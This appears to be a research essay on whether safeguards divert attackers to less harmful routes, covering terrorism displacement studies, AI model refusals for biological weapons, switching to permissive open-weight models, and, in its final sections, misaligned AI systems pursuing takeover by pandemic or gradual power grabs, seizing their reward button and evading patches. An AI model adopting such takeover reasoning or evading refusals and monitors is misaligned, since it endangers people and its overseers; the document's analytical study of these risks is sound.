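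Most of the studies also counted only international attacks, those involving people or institutions from more than one country. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports slightly more than three domestic attacks for every international one between 1970 and 2000. If a group stopped hijacking aircraft and began bombing its own country's police stations, its new attacks would not appear in the data, and the estimate of displacement would be too low.

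Hsu and Apel (2015) came closer to examining who switched by using the Global Terrorism Database to follow only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. This makes it more likely that a later rise in other attacks came from people the detectors had stopped. They found a mixture of displacement and diffusion that depended on the method of attack, target type and weapon. A group that loses one tactic may stop some related attacks and carry out more of others. This mixed result is probably closer to what happened than the averages from Lum and colleagues.

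### Whether the substitutes killed more people

Most of these studies counted events, which gives a kidnapping the same weight as a hijacking. The evidence on severity is unfavourable to diversion. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that kidnappings, the main substitute for hijackings, caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. If so, r was above 1, and the displacement may have been malign even if it was only partial. Most hijackers at the time wanted ransom, the release of prisoners, asylum or publicity, and could get those without killing passengers.

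But the 1970s are a poor guide to how deadly hijacking can be. On 11 September 2001, four hijackings killed almost 3,000 people, which also showed that screening had not closed the route. An analyst who estimated r from 1970s casualty figures would have missed the kind of event that causes most hijacking deaths, and would have concluded that hijacking was one of the milder forms of terrorism. This heavy-tail problem matters for policy because estimates from a few decades of data can rank two routes in the wrong order.

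The same difficulty affects the evidence on embassies. The United States strengthened its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985. Enders and Sandler found that in the long run there were fewer hostage sieges and more assassinations, as attackers went after diplomats and other officials outside the walls. This change may have been for the worse or for the better. An assassination is meant to kill, whereas a siege can end with everyone alive, but an assassination usually has one intended victim, and the 2004 school siege in Beslan killed 333 people. Lum and colleagues averaged the findings on embassies and diplomats and found no clear overall effect, with an estimated fall of 0.45 events (confidence interval −2.2 to +1.3).

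Todd Sandler argues in the NSF's *Game Theorist Describes Unintended Consequences of U.S. Counterterrorism Policies* that terrorists who turned from attacking buildings to attacking people may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more human harm. He and Enders also attribute the fact that terrorism became deadlier after the Cold War to a growing number of religious groups and amateurs, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in deadliness came from displacement.

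The number of incidents and the number of casualties can also move in opposite directions when no attack route has been blocked. According to Lum and colleagues, incidents without casualties fell after the Cold War ended, while attacks that killed or wounded people rose. After the 1986 US air raid on Libya, terrorist events rose by about 15 in the short run, but most of the increase was in threats, minor bombings and incidents without casualties. Event counts alone would have been misleading in both cases.

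### Aum Shinrikyo

These studies contain very few attackers who wanted to kill thousands. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group that tried to do so in more than one way. It attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1993, none of which is known to have killed anyone. The cult then concentrated on chemical weapons. Its nerve-agent attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 12 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

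No safeguard caused this switch, but it is still evidence of what a determined group does after losing its preferred route. Aum had money, scientists and a leader with apocalyptic beliefs, and it moved to another weapon that could cause mass casualties rather than to guns or ordinary explosives. An analyst who assumed such a group would fall back on a conventional attack would have set r far too low. Mass-casualty routes can be close substitutes for one another, as the nested model in the previous section allows.

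The switch increased actual deaths, because the biological programme had harmed no one and the one that replaced it killed about 20 people. Whether it increased expected deaths depends on how close the biological programme was to working. If that programme had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, its expected toll was 100 deaths, five times the number that followed. A single group's failures cannot show what the real chance was.

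### What carries over to AI-enabled harm

The lack of mass-casualty attempts is the biggest obstacle to using these figures for AI safeguards. The crime evaluations contain no reported attempts, and only 19 of the terrorist attacks that Clauset and colleagues analysed involved chemical or biological weapons. A before-and-after study of a safeguard against biological weapons would therefore have almost no biological attacks or attempts to count.

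The displaced shares from these studies carry over poorly to mass-casualty attackers, who are very different from the people studied. Bennett and Wright's 43% describes burglars deciding what to do with the rest of an evening. Someone who has planned a massacre for months has much more invested in it, and the findings from Bogotá and the airports both suggest that people with lasting aims look for alternatives. For organised groups, it is prudent to assume that d·m is at least 1. There is less evidence on lone attackers, but many of them die or go to prison after one attack, which keeps m low. This was not true of hijacking groups in the 1970s.

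Zimring's method of comparing deaths per attempt can be applied to biological attacks, as can his check on whether the two weapons attract different kinds of attacker, but the harm ratios do not carry over. Zimring could estimate that guns were five times as deadly as knives because Chicago's police had recorded thousands of attacks with each. Nobody has comparable records for biological attacks, so an analyst has to calculate r from separate estimates of success and severity, either of which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

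The interventions also differ in that a metal detector screens every passenger before boarding, whereas an AI model's refusal removes only the model's help. The crime and terrorism studies provide little evidence on how dangerous people remain when they continue on the same route without that help.

Diffusion of benefits might carry over to AI misuse, but nobody has good evidence that it does. People who misuse AI models may well be unsure what developers can detect or report to the police. That uncertainty could discourage some of them from related plans, but it could also send the more careful ones to tools that no developer monitors.

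Attackers also adapt, often after the evaluation has ended. Hijackings fell steeply in 1973, but according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, they rose again between 1978 and 1981, once hijackers had found ways around metal detectors. A study that ended in 1976 would have missed this rise and made the drop look lasting.

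## What happens when AI models withhold help with mass-casualty weapons

AI developers usually combine several kinds of safeguard against misuse. They filter hazardous material out of the training data so the model never learns it, and they train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block exchanges that look dangerous. Some developers restrict access, for example by reserving certain answers for verified researchers. Each method has weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may work out the removed knowledge from harmless material left in its training data, that further training can undo refusals, and that filters may block legitimate science.

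These safeguards withhold help but leave the attacker free to try something else. Reporting him to the police would do more, because if they arrest him, he can't switch to another route. The blog post *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* assumes that building a biological weapon with AI takes a long series of questions. If a monitoring system has a 5% chance of catching each dangerous question and the attacker has to ask 100, the chance of catching him before he finishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. But this calculation assumes that each detection is independent, and someone who has fooled the monitor once can probably do it again.

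One experimental safeguard might avoid displacement in a different way. The Forum describes systems that would detect a dangerous user and slow down or degrade the answers without telling him. Unlike an attacker who has been refused, one who thinks he is making progress has no reason to look for another plan. The drawback is that a researcher mistaken for a dangerous user would get bad answers without knowing it.

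### Three responses to a refusal

When a model refuses a request, the person who made it can ask another model, continue with the same weapon without AI, switch to a less severe kind of harm, or give up. Apart from giving up, only switching to a less severe harm lowers severity. If the person asks another model or continues without AI, the mass-casualty route is still open, and an analyst should count the attempt as leakage.

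As before, an analyst subtracts f·k for attackers who stay on the blocked route, where f is their share and k the fraction of their expected harm that remains. With separate terms for those who turn to another model (f₁·k₁) and those who carry on without AI (f₂·k₂), the retained benefit is

1 − f₁·k₁ − f₂·k₂ − d·m·r,

where d counts only those who change routes. Suppose, with invented shares, that a model refuses ten attackers whose attempts would each have caused 1,000 expected deaths with its help:

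| Response | Attackers | Expected deaths each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI model, equally helpful | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Same weapon without AI | 3 | 700 | 2,100 |
| Conventional attack | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Gives up | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10 | | 7,108 |

The refusals avoid only 29% of the harm. Of the 7,108 remaining deaths, 8 come from attackers who turn to guns or vehicles instead, which is the usual objection to safeguards. The other 7,100 come from people who stay on the original route, so how many people stay on it matters far more here than how deadly the substitute is.

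### Turning to another AI model

Models differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on questions written by specialists in fields such as virology and biosecurity. A model should refuse 398 of the questions when a member of the public asks them, and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The researchers asked each model every question ten times. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, and the most restrictive open-weight model refused 47.1%.

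Someone who tries several models therefore gets most of what he asks for. The least restrictive model alone answered 95.2% of the dangerous questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 97.5%. About 60% of the dangerous questions got an answer from at least one of four leading closed models, which users can reach only through their developers, even though one of the four refused about 95%. Marshall and colleagues point out that a user needs no technical skill to switch models, only the knowledge that the others exist. AI models are thus close substitutes, like the red and blue buses in the earlier example.

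A model that refuses a question may answer it later. When the researchers retested the four closed models in July 2026, weeks after the original tests, the refusal rate on the dangerous questions had risen by 28 percentage points for one model, hardly changed for another, and fallen by 12 and 15 points for the other two. An attacker refused by one of those last two in May might have got an answer in July. Some newer models don't refuse reliably either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 64.6% for its own model on the same questions, the second highest of the 13 models it compared.

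These percentages show how often a model answers, not how much the answers help. Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if it was incomplete or wrong, and many of the most permissive models were older or smaller. An attacker who moves to a worse model gets less useful help, and how much less depends on how far the permissive models lag behind the best ones.

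Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The actual lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. It also warns that companies hosting open models for others may run them badly, which would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

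Estimates for cyberattack skills are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber results, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

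The effect of a lag of a few months depends on how AI's usefulness to attackers grows. Suppose that AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success, and that the multiplier doubles every year. An attacker using a model four months behind the best one then has 2^(−1/3), or 79%, of the chance he would have had with the best one, so k₁ is 0.79. With a lag of eight months, k₁ is 0.63. Refusals by the best models then remove between a fifth and two fifths of the expected harm from attackers who switch models. But if the ability to help with a dangerous step arrives all at once, k₁ could be close to zero until an open model catches up and close to 1 afterwards. The safeguard would then delay these attackers, and the delay would be valuable only if somebody used it to prepare.

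Developers can't take back an open release. AISI explains that once anyone can download a model, users can remove its safeguards, run it on private computers and share copies, and the developer can no longer monitor or ban them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary from the organisation behind the test, concludes that the strongest safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open ones are freely available. That seems right for an organised group that compares its options, but it may be too pessimistic about a lone attacker who uses whatever chatbot he already has and takes a refusal as a sign that someone is watching.

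### Carrying on without AI

The harm that remains when an attacker carries on alone depends on how much AI would have helped him. If AI multiplies his chance of success by u, then taking it away removes a fraction

1 − 1/u

of the expected harm. The best evidence on u for beginners comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience the use of a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They set them tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers turned off.

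Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. More of them also reached nearly every intermediate step. After seeing how few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. With it, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

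With u at 1.4, a refusal removes about 30% of the expected harm from an attacker who carries on alone, and the 700 deaths in the table are based on this figure. The reduction is 62% at the top of the interval for u. At the bottom, AI was a hindrance, so refusing to help would raise the attacker's chance of success by about a third.

The uncertainty is this wide partly because so few people succeeded. The researchers calculated that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain secretly, and didn't ask anyone to carry out the whole process. The estimate therefore leaves out any help AI gives with acquiring materials or joining the steps together.

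AI seems to help more with planning. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use a version of Claude without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. But an eight-person laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, using basic protocols, found no sign that AI helped.

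The models in the Hong trial are also out of date. Participants got GPT-5 only in the trial's last two weeks, and it scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. By April 2026, a closed model had reached 159.4 and an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, had reached 151.6. The index measures general ability rather than biology, and the uncertainty around each score is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6. Even so, an attacker refused by a closed model in spring 2026 could probably have downloaded an open-weight model about as capable as those the participants used, instead of carrying on without AI.

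If AI helps only a little, refusals might divert hardly anyone, because an attacker who loses only 30% of his chance of success has little reason to change weapons. But his decision depends on how much he thinks he has lost. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to see it as less helpful. (Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model.) Refused attackers may similarly overestimate what they are missing, which would make them more willing to give up or try something else.

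### Known and novel weapons

The Hong trial tested beginners, who mainly need help reproducing existing weapons, and that help affects their chance of success. But an expert might use AI to design something worse than any existing weapon, which would affect severity as well. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own can "raise the ceiling" by letting experts test and refine many more designs.

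Developers draw the same line between known and novel weapons. Marshall and colleagues summarise several system cards, in which companies report their tests of a new model. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that the model could plausibly help people with a basic technical background pursue known biological weapons, so it applied its stronger safeguards. It also judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns help to experts. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 rates the model "High" for biological and chemical capability. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "High" means meaningful help to novices with known threats, and the next level, "Critical", covers helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

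Neither rating measures uplift. Anthropic said in 2025 that it first turned on the stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that its model would help people with basic training. That is a sensible reason for precaution, but it implies only that u might be well above 1. The ratings also depend heavily on written tests, and the Hong trial suggests that these can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a real laboratory.

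An expert who can't get help with a novel weapon may fall back on a known one. An analyst who defines routes broadly would count this as leakage because the expert is still working on a biological attack, even though expected harm could fall a great deal if the novel weapon would have been both feasible and much worse. Analysts can avoid this problem by treating novel and known weapons as separate routes with separate estimates of harm.

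### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Forecasts can give an estimate of the combined effect of safeguards without measuring each leak. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biosecurity and biology for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell back to 0.4%.

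Taken at face value, the measures lower the yearly chance by 1.1 percentage points. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the lowest toll in the question, that would prevent about 1,100 expected deaths a year. At 8 expected deaths per conventional attempt, as in the earlier example, displaced attackers would have to make about 140 more attempts a year to cancel the gain. That seems unlikely, given how few people have ever tried to cause an epidemic.

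The forecasts cover only epidemics, so they account for people who switch models or carry on alone but leave out harm from conventional attacks. They also combine the effects of AI safeguards and DNA screening. A model's refusal affects only people who rely on that model, whereas a DNA supplier that checks its orders can stop a buyer whichever model advised him. Part of the predicted fall in risk would therefore remain even if every attacker could download a permissive model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that measures outside the AI model become especially important as unsafeguarded models catch up.

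Experts may also have overestimated how much AI adds to the risk. In a forecasting study linked to the Hong trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. If respondents to the epidemic survey made the same kind of error, safeguards have less risk to remove than their forecasts imply.

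### Turning to a less severe harm

The case for diversion rests on the response with the weakest evidence. BioTIER records only whether a model refuses, since its questions come from researchers, not attackers. Participants in the Hong trial had no refusals to respond to. Anthropic's 2025 post on biological risk says the company monitors its platforms for signs of misuse and sometimes acts on them, but gives no figures for what refused users did next. None of these sources gives a value for d.

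A developer could learn something by checking its records to see whether users its model refused later asked about other kinds of attack. The results would be hard to interpret, because most people who ask a model about dangerous biology are students and scientists. If, hypothetically, one refused user in 10,000 were a would-be attacker, a study of 100,000 refused users would include about ten, and the developer would need some way to identify them. The developer also couldn't follow anyone who closed their account, and someone who turned to a gun or a vehicle would not need to ask an AI model anything.

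For now, an analyst has to estimate d from the attacker's motives and skills. It is probably low among organised groups with scientific staff, who can use another model or manage without one. It may be higher among lone attackers, but refusing them help removes less expected harm because their biological plan had so little chance of success from the start.

### Whether a cyberattack is still the lesser harm

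An attacker who is refused help with a mass-casualty weapon can ask AI for help with a cyberattack instead. Safeguards against cyber misuse are weaker, at least on open models. AISI found that they hardly impeded its cyber tests of two leading open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another open-weight model helped with offensive cyber operations without objection in a joint British and American evaluation.

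A cyberattack would probably still do less harm than a biological one. Most cyberattacks cause financial losses and delays rather than deaths, and the victims can usually restore their systems. Anthropic argues that a virus, unlike weapons with more local effects, could spread far beyond its first target. To kill thousands of people, a cyberattacker would also have to find a computer that controls something deadly, defeat its defenders, and prevent the operators from stepping in. The simulated networks in AISI's tests have no active defenders, so success there is weak evidence of success against a well-guarded power station. Open models also remain behind closed ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

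AI also helps the people who defend computers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

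However, the gap in severity may be narrowing. AISI says that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity as well as for biology and chemistry. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, similar abilities will soon be available without safeguards.

Low cost may matter even more than severity, because it raises m, the number of attempts. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A hacker working from a country that won't arrest him can also keep attacking, whereas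 most conventional attackers are soon killed or imprisoned.

How much benefit a refusal keeps when it diverts someone to a cyberattack depends partly on how an analyst compares money with lives. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. Suppose an AI model refuses to help a man with a biological weapons attempt that would have caused 1,000 expected deaths, and he instead carries out one cyberattack on NotPetya's scale. California's definition of catastrophic risk implies about $20 million per casualty, so the damage equals 500 casualties and the refusal keeps half of its benefit. A second such attack would cancel the rest. OpenAI's definition implies roughly $100 million per casualty, so the refusal keeps 90% of its benefit after one attack. The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave to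 experts implies $100,000 per casualty, which makes the cyberattack 100 times worse than the attempt it replaced.

Most refused attackers could not cause another NotPetya, and bankrupting a shipping company would do little for someone who wants to kill people. For that kind of attacker, cyberattack is probably still the lesser harm, with r well below 1. But an extortionist or saboteur might find it almost as good as the original plan, and could repeat it cheaply. Cyberattack also may not stay a mild substitute for long, because the models available to attackers change every few months. A developer that protects its models against serious cyber misuse as well as biological misuse depends less on cyberattack staying mild, though it can do nothing about models that attackers download from someone else.

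## Whether a misaligned AI system can be diverted to a less harmful route

A misaligned AI system may not share the limits of skill, money and nerve that make some human attackers give up. When one of its plans is blocked, it can switch to the next best. Diversion then saves lives only if the next plan kills fewer people, and there is a well-known argument that it usually won't.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

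*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that an AI system blocked from one harmful plan may choose a similar one. Suppose a system searches for the plan that best serves its goal and settles on X. Its programmers don't like X, so they add a penalty for everything they think of as X. When the system searches again, the best plan left may be X′, the plan most similar to X that avoids the penalty. Similar plans tend to have similar effects, so X′ may well do nearly as much harm as X.

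The article's example is a system whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine, and when they penalise every prohibited drug, it starts looking for a new one. After further patches, it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying people to do it, then advertising to persuade people to take it. After the programmers penalise that too, the system behaves well for a while. Then it becomes too capable for them to correct, and it works out how to make human brains produce their own opiates.

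As in the red and blue bus example, the system replaces each patched route with a nearly identical one. In the terms used for human attackers, displacement is total (d = 1) and the harm ratio is close to 1, so almost none of the patch's benefit is left.

The argument holds only if the system chooses plans by their consequences, there are more plans than the programmers can foresee, and the programmers cannot define exactly what they want. The second condition fails in noughts and crosses, where a programmer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square works almost like it. Chess has far too many positions to list, but checkmate can be defined exactly, so nobody needs to patch a chess program's definition of it.

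Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, restates the problem with a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase while rushing. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that, it breaks a red one. He points out that the robot rushed because rushing scored well, so similar behaviour probably scores well too. He would like the robot to treat the bans as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. But he leaves open whether a system could learn this without also learning to manipulate the people who set the bans.

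Something similar happened in a naval wargame in the early 1980s. Eurisko, a program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a tournament. The rules made each side hold back part of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The rules allowed this, but players had only done it in desperation. From 1982 the organisers made the swap slower. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to preserve the fleet's agility.

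I would not call sinking a ship similar to swapping it, though both tactics are meant to stop damaged ships from handicapping the rest.

Blocking a system's plan without changing its goal can therefore lead it to a quite different plan, which might do more harm than the first or much less.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that patching a bad goal is hopeless. He sees this as a reason not to build systems that maximise one thing and rely on ad hoc penalties to rule out bad solutions, and he expects most reasonable developers to avoid such designs anyway. Others reply that a child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed, and that AI systems which learn from examples may generalise in the same way. But these systems can also generalise badly. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards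 is that the button was pressed, and a system that learns this explanation has a reason to seize the button.

Most safeguards against mass-casualty routes also work differently from a penalty, because a system can't escape them by finding a plan just outside the definition of what is penalized. A stockpile of protective masks, for example, makes biological attacks less deadly whoever attempts them. But the system can still turn to another weapon, or to a plan that needs no weapon.

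### Whether the route or the goal sets the death toll

Whether closing a route saves lives depends on why people would die. A system might kill people as a step towards its goal, for instance to stop them from switching it off. Or they might die because of what the system does once it is in control. Expected deaths from one attempt to seize control are

K + p·E,

where K is the expected number of people killed by the attempt itself, p is its chance of success, and E is the expected number of further deaths after a success.

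Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system plans to seize control with a pandemic that kills 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people whether or not the takeover succeeds. Safeguards close that route, so it tries to acquire money and political influence gradually instead, which kills 10 million. The table gives expected deaths in millions:

| After a successful takeover | Pandemic, 50% chance of success | Gradual route, 50% chance | Gradual route, 10% chance |
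|---|---|---|---|
| The survivors live | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone left dies | 5,000 | 4,005 | 809 |

If the system would let survivors live after taking control, mass death is only a means of getting there, and closing the pandemic route removes 99.5% of the expected deaths even though a takeover remains just as likely. If the survivors would die too, closing that route removes only 20%. That reduction comes entirely from cases where the takeover fails, because a failed pandemic plot still kills 2 billion people and a failed gradual takeover doesn't. If the takeover were certain to succeed, closing the route would therefore not reduce the number of deaths in this second scenario.

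A block can also help by forcing the system onto a slower or more visible route that is more likely to fail. In the last column, the chance of success drops to 10%, and the block removes 84% of the expected deaths even with a lethal end state. But this assumes that the system doesn't try again after a failure. If nobody notices the failures and the system can keep trying, seven independent attempts give it a 52% chance of at least one success, slightly higher than its chance with the pandemic.

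The second-best argument is more reassuring here than it was for human attackers. A system that cares only about gaining control, and estimates its chances correctly, would already have chosen the route with the highest p. Closing that route can't raise its chance of success, so expected deaths go up only if the substitute kills more people along the way. (An impatient system is an exception, since it may have preferred a quick route to a surer one.)

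The exception about deaths along the way matters when the safeguard closes a quiet route. If the system in the example had started with the gradual plan and a safeguard blocked it, the system might turn to the pandemic. Its chance of success might be no higher, but the attempt would kill up to 2 billion more people.

### Whether the end state would be lethal

Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that a system with no concern for people would kill everyone, however it came to power. It could use the energy stored in living things. If it enclosed the sun to collect its output, the Earth would freeze. Leaving people alone would also be a risk to the system, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. If this argument is right, blocking a weapon would change only how such a system kills everyone.

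Christiano replied that killing everyone would gain the system very little, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it. A faint preference for keeping people alive could then outweigh the gain. He put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%, and thought the deaths would more likely have other causes than pure indifference. AI systems at war with one another might be unable to spare the time or resources to protect people. Killing or threatening people might be the easiest way for a weak system to win. Or a system might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

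Safeguards against weapons mainly address one of these causes, the weak system that would kill as a means to an end. They would do little to stop a system whose goal is to use the Earth for something else.

Soares answered that his post was only about a system that doesn't care at all, and that whether AI will care is a separate question. He does believe it won't, and he thinks making a very capable system care even slightly about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

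### How many people a takeover might kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives rough estimates for these possibilities. He defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, except through trades with humans that the systems largely honour. Given a takeover, he guesses that about 50% of people alive at the time die in expectation, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

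He gives three reasons why people would die:

- Industrial expansion could make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. He puts the chance that this kills a high fraction of people at 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction, and expects it to kill about 30% of people on average.
- Killing people could help the systems to take or keep power. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
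- The systems could actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

His estimate for industrial expansion depends on how little the systems would lose by sparing people. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, which he equates to losing well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a small motive to accept that loss, either because they care slightly about people or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, perhaps because the systems are impatient or racing one another.

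These figures give a rough estimate of how many lives a block on mass-casualty weapons could save if it worked perfectly but didn't prevent the takeover. It could prevent only the killing that helps the systems gain or keep power. If the three causes of death are independent and active malice kills about 6% of people on average, all three together kill 51%, close to Greenblatt's total. The other two causes without the killing for power kill 34%. The block would save about 1.3 billion of 8 billion people, a third of those expected to die. The other two thirds would still die because of what the systems did with their power.

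That calculation leaves out failed takeover attempts. Greenblatt notes that these could also kill many people, especially if there are many rogue systems and one of them benefits from a pandemic. He adds that measures that don't stop a takeover in the long run could still reduce these deaths.

Greenblatt's critics mostly think he is too optimistic. One of them compares slight concern for people to a slight taste for apples. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys no apples, and a system that values a galaxy more than the Earth won't give up a galaxy to save the Earth. Greenblatt replies that he means concern strong enough for a system to give up a small fraction of its resources, however large that fraction is in absolute terms, just as many people wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he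 later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them, to about 35%, and his estimate of the chance of something like extinction to about 25%. Under those revised estimates, blocking weapons could prevent a smaller share of the deaths.

They also disagree about how useful killing would be. Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that a system that killed many people early would provoke a stronger response while it was still weak. It might do better to build up power slowly. The usual reply is that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule and countries to trade with, and an AI system needs neither. One commenter expects a system only a little more capable than humanity to kill nearly everyone, because people could otherwise launch missiles at it or build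 a competitor.

Greenblatt agrees that weaker systems are likely to kill a higher fraction of people, since they would struggle to win any other way. If so, closing mass-casualty routes is most useful against weaker systems, which may fail without those routes. A much more powerful system could win without them, and whether people survived would depend on its goals.

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects about 89% of people to die if there is an AI takeover. He thinks the death toll would be either very low or nearly total. Including outcomes without a takeover, he gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance of anything in between.

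One of his reasons is that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight, which would force the system to exterminate them or lose. Another is that societies withstand strain until some part of them fails, as hospitals keep deaths down in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed. He also compares takeovers to fatal airliner accidents. He says about half of these kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share. He doubts that a rogue system would be rational enough to weigh what it would give up by sparing people, because current models behave erratically when they defy instructions.

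The airliner comparison is weak evidence about AI, but the point about societies collapsing matters for diversion. If deaths jump once hospitals, power grids and armies fail, a substitute attack slightly milder than the original could kill far fewer people, provided it didn't cause those failures. If it still did, the same reduction in severity would save hardly anyone.

Greenblatt and Levin agree that their disagreement shouldn't change priorities much. Greenblatt argues that whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% makes little difference to what people should do now, because either way it would end human control and probably make the future much worse. That is a sensible view about whether to prevent takeovers, but whether to spend money on closing mass-casualty routes depends on how many of the deaths come from those routes.

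### Survival without control

If only deaths are counted, a diversion that leaves people alive but permanently powerless looks like a great success. Soares, however, says he is mostly focused on making the future of the physical universe wonderful, and that it matters little by comparison whether humanity goes extinct or survives on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. Christiano also cares a great deal about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, not only about whether people literally die.

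A commenter on Soares's post objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argues that telling them AI will almost certainly kill everyone, if that isn't true, would mislead them the way false claims about climate change do. Soares disputes that most people have these priorities. He thinks many would say they do if asked, but would change their minds on reflection.

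This dispute reverses the argument about giving extinction extra weight. People who give it that weight because of the lost future may not see much gain if humanity survives but loses control, since most of that future is lost anyway, but those who count only people already alive should see an enormous gain, even if the survivors never govern themselves again.

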